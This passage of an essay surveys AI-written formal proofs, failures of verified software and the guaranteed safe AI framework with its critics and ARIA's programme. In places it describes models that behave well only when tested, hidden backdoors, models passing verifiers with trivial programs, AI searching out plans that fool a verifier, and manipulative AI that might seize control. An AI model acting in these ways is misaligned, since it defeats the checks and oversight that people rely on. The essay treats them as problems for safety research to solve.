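The usually quoted figures, including Tegmark's 82 per cent for Dafny, come from the right-hand column, so no single model achieved them. Dafny was easiest partly because it uses ordinary mathematical integers, while a proof in Verus must handle the limits of machine integers. Bursuc and colleagues suspected that the models' Lean training data was mostly mathematics, with few proofs about programs.

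The tasks were also small, typically solvable in under 100 lines. In a sample of successful solutions, the researchers found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. For these, the proofs were valid but did not establish what the researchers had intended.

Scores were lower on harder tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent in Dafny, 24.7 per cent in Verus and 7.8 per cent in Lean, even with 15 rounds of corrections. Models sometimes passed the verifier with a trivial program that satisfied the specification but wasn't the algorithm requested.

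Progress was fast in 2026, especially once researchers let models work as agents that run tools and revise their own attempts. *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the success rate on one set of Lean programming tasks from 15 to 55 per cent on a small budget, and also verified heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm. *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7 per cent on DafnyBench, where the best model had scored 68 per cent in 2024 and 89 per cent in 2025. But in DafnyBench the model is given the program and only has to add missing proof hints, and *AxDafny* did much worse on a set of competition problems.

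By October, agents with no special tools could solve 93 to 100 of 100 Lean proof tasks from software projects, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). Claude Opus 5's score at low effort fell from 99 to 87 under a stricter rule against proofs that rely on extra axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. The researchers tested only a fifth of the full benchmark, but the scores still suggest progress, because results in Lean had been by far the weakest of any language a year earlier.

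AI produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, and Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) reports that four systems solve all its problems, at an average cost of between $0.56 and $9.35 per problem. Problems in such tests come with the theorem already stated, whereas the seL4 team had to find more than 150 invariants that fitted together. Multiplying the price of a theorem by the size of a kernel would therefore give a misleading estimate of the cost of verifying the kernel. Still, the cost of writing a proof has fallen sharply, and deciding what to prove accounts for a growing share of the remaining cost.

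Use of verified software has grown more slowly. According to Buterin, researchers have verified implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and other cryptography in browsers. Several recent projects come from the blockchain industry. *StarkWare's Gold Standard of Soundness with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Lean proofs that the company's technology correctly translates programs into the polynomial equations it uses to check them. In March the company still called the work labour-intensive. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes giving similar work to AI, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* covers the cryptography for a planned upgrade to protect against quantum computers. Unlike most programs, software like this has precise requirements and bugs that can cost a fortune.

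### Where verified software has failed

Buterin lists many cases in which a proof did not prevent a failure. The oldest is an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages could also factor n, which was meant to be reassuring because factoring large numbers is hard.

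Ronald Rivest noticed that the same proof shows an attacker how to recover the key. The attacker picks a number x, sends x² mod n and tricks the owner of the key into decrypting it. The answer y is also a square root of x² mod n, so (x − y)(x + y) is a multiple of n. About half the time y is neither x nor −x (mod n), and then the greatest common divisor of x − y and n is one of the secret primes. Rabin's theorem was true, but it did not cover attackers who could ask for decryptions.

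People checked Rabin's proof by hand, but machine-checked software has failed too. In 2011 researchers found that CompCert, a verified C compiler, could produce an instruction with a memory offset of −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The formal description of the processor didn't limit the offset, because CompCert's developers had assumed that a later tool would catch such values. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, could produce different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The faulty code, written for certain ARM processors, had not been fully verified. Buterin attributes such failures to developers verifying only part of a system or forgetting to specify something important.

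The lean-zip case from April 2026 is an especially clear example of the limits of what a proof covers. lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib, written in Lean. Its proofs cover the compression code and establish, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A researcher had Claude attack it over a weekend with fuzzing tools, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes.

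In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a malicious archive could make the program fail, because nobody had verified the part that reads archives. More seriously, it found a heap buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. The bug, which lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved, affected every version of Lean released up to then.

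Neither bug in the researcher's post was in the proved code, so when bumbledraven (2026) shared it on Hacker News as *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a commenter complained that the title was unfair. But an attacker can use a bug in the runtime just as well as one in the proved code. Developers who move to Lean for its proofs also share one unverified runtime, so a single flaw in it could expose all of their programs.

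### What cheap proofs do for defenders

Cheap proofs could still change the economics of security. A defender who only looks for bugs has to keep matching what attackers spend, while a proof is a one-time expense. Attackers can't find the flaws it rules out however much they spend, and everyone who uses the software benefits. Programmers have to redo part of the proof when they change the code, but AI makes that cheaper too.

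Patching helps defenders too. Once a defender finds and fixes a flaw, attackers can never use it, according to an essay on Bruce Schneier's security blog. Buterin quotes a post by the browser maker Mozilla, which believes that software contains a limited number of defects and that defenders can now find them all. The post never mentions formal verification. But the essay also describes AI-written code as generally full of vulnerabilities, and programmers are adding a lot of it.

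Most of the software in greatest need of protection is old. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists browsers, government systems, hospitals and water treatment plants among the places where verification would be valuable. Little of this software has a formal specification, and its developers did not write it with proofs in mind. Attackers can use AI to search it for vulnerabilities today, while verified replacements take time to build and install.

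Anyone rewriting old code must also decide what the new version should do. Runtime Verification converted some C code from the Linux kernel into Rust and compared the two versions on 54,019 generated inputs. The work exposed a mistake in the original, which calculated a buffer's size in 32-bit arithmetic that could overflow. Rust code proved equivalent to the original would have kept the mistake.

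Side channels remain a problem even for well-specified new code. An attacker can sometimes recover a secret key by measuring a device's power consumption while it encrypts messages. Researchers can prove resistance to such attacks, but only against an assumed attacker, such as one who can observe a fixed number of points in a circuit. Buterin notes that real circuits also leak information when a value changes from one moment to the next, which this assumption leaves out.

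No proof about a wallet can stop its owner from being tricked into approving a payment to a thief, because the wallet is correctly following the owner's instruction. Buterin classed this problem as info-defence in 2023 and suggested that wallets explain what people are about to sign and warn them about scams. If verified software makes break-ins harder, criminals will have more reason to deceive people instead, which AI also helps them do.

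Cheap proofs therefore probably favour defenders in the small cores that Buterin describes, where a few experts can agree on the requirements and millions of people can use the result. Elsewhere, attackers may keep the advantage for years. How long depends partly on who pays to replace the old systems, since a company that loses little when its customers' data leaks has little reason to buy even a cheap proof. Buterin's most useful suggestion about this is to make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI hacks into it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. He made it in *d/acc: one year later*, before he had said anything about the price of proofs.

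## The guaranteed safe AI framework and its critics, from 2024

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that attach a quantitative guarantee to an AI system's safety. David Dalrymple of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse of Oxford wrote the paper with 15 co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Several of the approaches were their own. They wanted guarantees about what an AI does to the world outside the computer, whereas proofs about wallets and kernels concern what happens inside it.

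### Why they thought testing was not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to become safer in the way that bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers came to understand structures better. AI developers mostly build a model, ask testers to look for dangerous behaviour and fix what they find. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

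Testing can also produce a numerical estimate of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without one. At 95 per cent confidence, the test supports only a rate below about three per million miles. Both estimates also assume that conditions stay the same, so they may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

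Advanced AI poses problems that bridges don't. A model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Someone might plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A powerful AI would also change the world it works in, creating conditions nobody had tested it under.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

One of the paper's eight examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. Its safety specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept useful ones. For each sequence, a verifier checks that the risk of harm is below a conservative limit.

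The verifier acts as the gatekeeper Omohundro described, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. The world model is separate from whatever the AI has learned, and people should be able to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing well.

The formal definition, in an appendix, starts with a set A of actions, a set S of world states and a set O of observations. Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X.

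- The policy π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A) is the AI's behaviour. Given everything the AI has seen and done, it gives the probability of each next action.
- The world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes.
- The safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1] gives a score between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model.
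- The verifier V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) calculates that score or a range for it.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies within a permissible set, which society should ideally choose by collective deliberation.

The world model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the exact probabilities. Suppose biologists can say only that printing a certain sequence would cause harm with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The lowest probability of no harm in this range, ψ, is 0.999. A verifier that can't calculate ψ exactly might return the range from 0.998 to 1. If regulators accept only scores of at least 0.9999, the machine must not print the sequence. A machine that refused every order would score 1, so the specification must also require some useful work. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle uncertainty about human behavior in the same way. The model would list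 a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to check the plan against all of them.

"Harm" needs a definition as well. The paper suggests that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a synthesiser refuses to make an ingredient for a new vaccine, and a patient falls ill. The refusal caused harm if the default is the health of a vaccinated person, but not if it is the health people could expect before the vaccine existed. The mathematics works with either default, so people still have to choose one.

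Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | In between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
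| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only some of these levels count as guaranteed safe AI. Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8 the verifier can stop at any time and calculate how much it has left unchecked, and at level 9 it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever. The paper's definition allows these guarantees, but they are little help to someone who has to decide today. A high level for one part can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a flawless proof based on a level 1 world model, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, is only as reliable as the simulator.

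### What happens when the world model is wrong

A footnote in the paper gives a formula for this. Suppose the verifier has proved an n-step plan safe according to the world model, and the model is wrong about each step with probability at most ε, whatever happened in the earlier steps. The model is then right about all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In that case the proof applies, so the plan is safe with at least that probability.

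If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 0.999 after 1,000 steps but only 0.37 after a million. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes and a million in less than 12 days. To guarantee 0.999 for a year, its designers would need an ε of about 3 in 100 billion. The true probability of safety may be higher, because a plan can turn out well even if the model is wrong.

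The guarantee requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step whatever has happened so far. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, the errors could be spread across runs so that nearly every run contains one. The guarantee then falls to 1 − nε, which is zero after a million steps.

Estimating ε again requires testing, this time of the model. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is at most one in a million, testers would need about three million steps without an error, in conditions like those the AI will face.

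Even a carefully measured error rate could be misleading if the AI searches for plans that the verifier will accept. If the model underestimates the danger of a few unusual molecules, a search through millions of designs may well find them, and an error rate measured on ordinary designs would be far too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if the model's predictions fail. The backup has to be good, because switching off a self-driving car in traffic, for example, would be dangerous. If monitoring caught 99 per cent of the model's errors before they did damage, the guarantee after a million steps would rise from 0.37 to 0.99. They also suggest approving an AI for only a limited time before verifying it again.

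### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson published his critique in August 2024. He thought formal verification was useful for finding bugs but would not produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of his main examples was the DNA screener.

Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on part of the landing computer for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out errors in the computer's logical design, but not a short circuit or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. Eliminating all the software risk would have lowered the failure rate only to about 40 per cent.

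The DNA screener also needs a model of biology. Dickson said the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people is to simulate the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a deliberately simple cell, with 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take about 10^18 times as much computation, even if each were as simple as that cell and none interacted.

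This objection goes too far when applied to a screener that only has to limit a risk. Such a screener can refuse any sequence whose effects are uncertain, without predicting the course of an illness. But it would then refuse many of the new sequences that researchers most want to study, and accepting more of them would require the better model that Dickson says nobody can build.

Even a perfect simulation would need data about the body it starts from. Google scientists mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. One of them said a map of an entire brain was unlikely in the next few decades. Dickson was right that this problem deserved more than the footnote Dalrymple and colleagues gave it, which says that researchers would have to infer the missing facts from observations and allow for uncertainty.

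He also doubted that AI would help in time. Experts have already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems, and he expected artificial general intelligence to be only as good as an expert. This is his weakest argument, because a million such systems could do 24 million hours of work in a day. But laboratory experiments and data collection would still take time.

Dickson's last objection was that checking a proof doesn't by itself remove the need for trust. A buyer who checks a proof about a DNA synthesiser still doesn't know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can check even less. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs without having to trust each other, and they compare this to nuclear treaties. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require intensive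 and continuous inspections. The nuclear comparison supports him, since countries send inspectors to nuclear sites.

### How defenders replied

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but still thought engineers could design provably safe systems. He also said that physics does have a complete set of rules. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. Even if Carroll is right, someone who knows the equations may still be unable to solve them for a human body, and would still need data on its initial state. Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone who knew only quantum field theory could predict how water freezes under pressure.

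Omohundro also reported that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026. AI has since written the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so that forecast has held up well. But better theorem proving mostly helps with the verifier, which Dickson had already accepted AI would probably improve. He thought the harder work was in the world model and the specification.

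A supporter of proof-carrying code explained why this work is hard even without biology. Programmers can prove that a program resists certain attacks. To prove that it never harms anything else, they would have to show that no harmless-looking series of requests could trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. The proof would need a description of every system the program might affect. Omohundro replied to another participant that he was focusing on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, which is much more achievable. His suggestion that a DNA synthesiser should print only from an approved list also avoids modelling biology.

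Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee. This is reasonable only if the uncertainty can be estimated, which is hardest in the new situations that worry them most.

They also argue that an AI could seize control only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, and that this ability would show that accurate world models are possible. But the AI's knowledge might be encoded in a network that nobody can interpret. The verifier's task is also harder than the AI's, because the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it might approve, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

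Their last and best answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. People can check an explicit assumption, argue about it and monitor whether it still holds. But a detailed model isn't always the best use of effort, because a locked door or a list of permitted sequences can provide a lot of safety with only a very crude model.

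Martinez Suñe, a computer scientist who now works at ARIA, objected that Dickson was wrong to say the framework's advocates expected a failure rate of zero. The 2024 paper does allow a specification to include a probability of harm. Dickson had based his claim on Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, which made stronger claims. A limit on the failure rate still depends on the world model, so most of Dickson's objections also apply to this more modest goal.

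Two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, made a similarly modest case in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. Goldhaber expected guarantees for particular areas such as power infrastructure, where engineers might show that an AI's plans have only a one in a million chance of breaking the specification. Such a guarantee is far more plausible than one for a chatbot, because power engineers already know much about how their equipment behaves.

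Ammann later answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She wrote that the approach was meant for AI systems that might be too dangerous to talk to directly, because they could exploit human psychology. One reader asked how anyone could write a model that covers everything a manipulative AI might get a person to do. If the model lets the person do anything, the verifier would reject almost every plan that involves talking to people. Allowing the AI only to submit designs for a verifier to check would reduce the problem, but it would also limit the work the AI can do.

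A critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the hope of verifying significant safety properties "risible" and added that nobody with a real guarantee would need to monitor the system. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and engineers monitor the system to find out when it isn't. Another reader thought that most of the plan would come too late to matter, but that AI could do a lot for software security.

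### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and that began in mid-2024. In the original plan, some researchers would build a language and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, others would train AI to use these tools, and a third group would apply the results to real systems. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme was also meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper of this kind.

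The applied work began in 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams across the UK looking for quantitative safety guarantees. One team chose drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team identified the most promising uses for AI and is now building and testing tools with industrial partners.

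In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon learn most of the necessary skills. He thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools. The Lean results of October 2026 suggest he was right about general-purpose models.

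ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although the nine existing projects could finish. ARIA had hoped to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots, assuming that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, added in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Without such an agreement, a guarantee protects only people who use systems that their owners chose to verify. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

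ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a format in which teams build verified products while a "red team" attacks them with AI tools. This is a good test because attackers don't have to accept the defenders' assumptions.

The change brings the programme closer to the verification Dickson thought worthwhile, but ARIA attributes it to the pace of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to any failure to model the physical world. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids, medical devices and scientific models. For some scientific models, she suggests checking that they are consistent instead of proving them correct. This is easier, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the world. Like Dickson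 in 2024, she says that showing a proof belongs to the system in front of the user is an unsolved problem. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to fund another round of applications before then.
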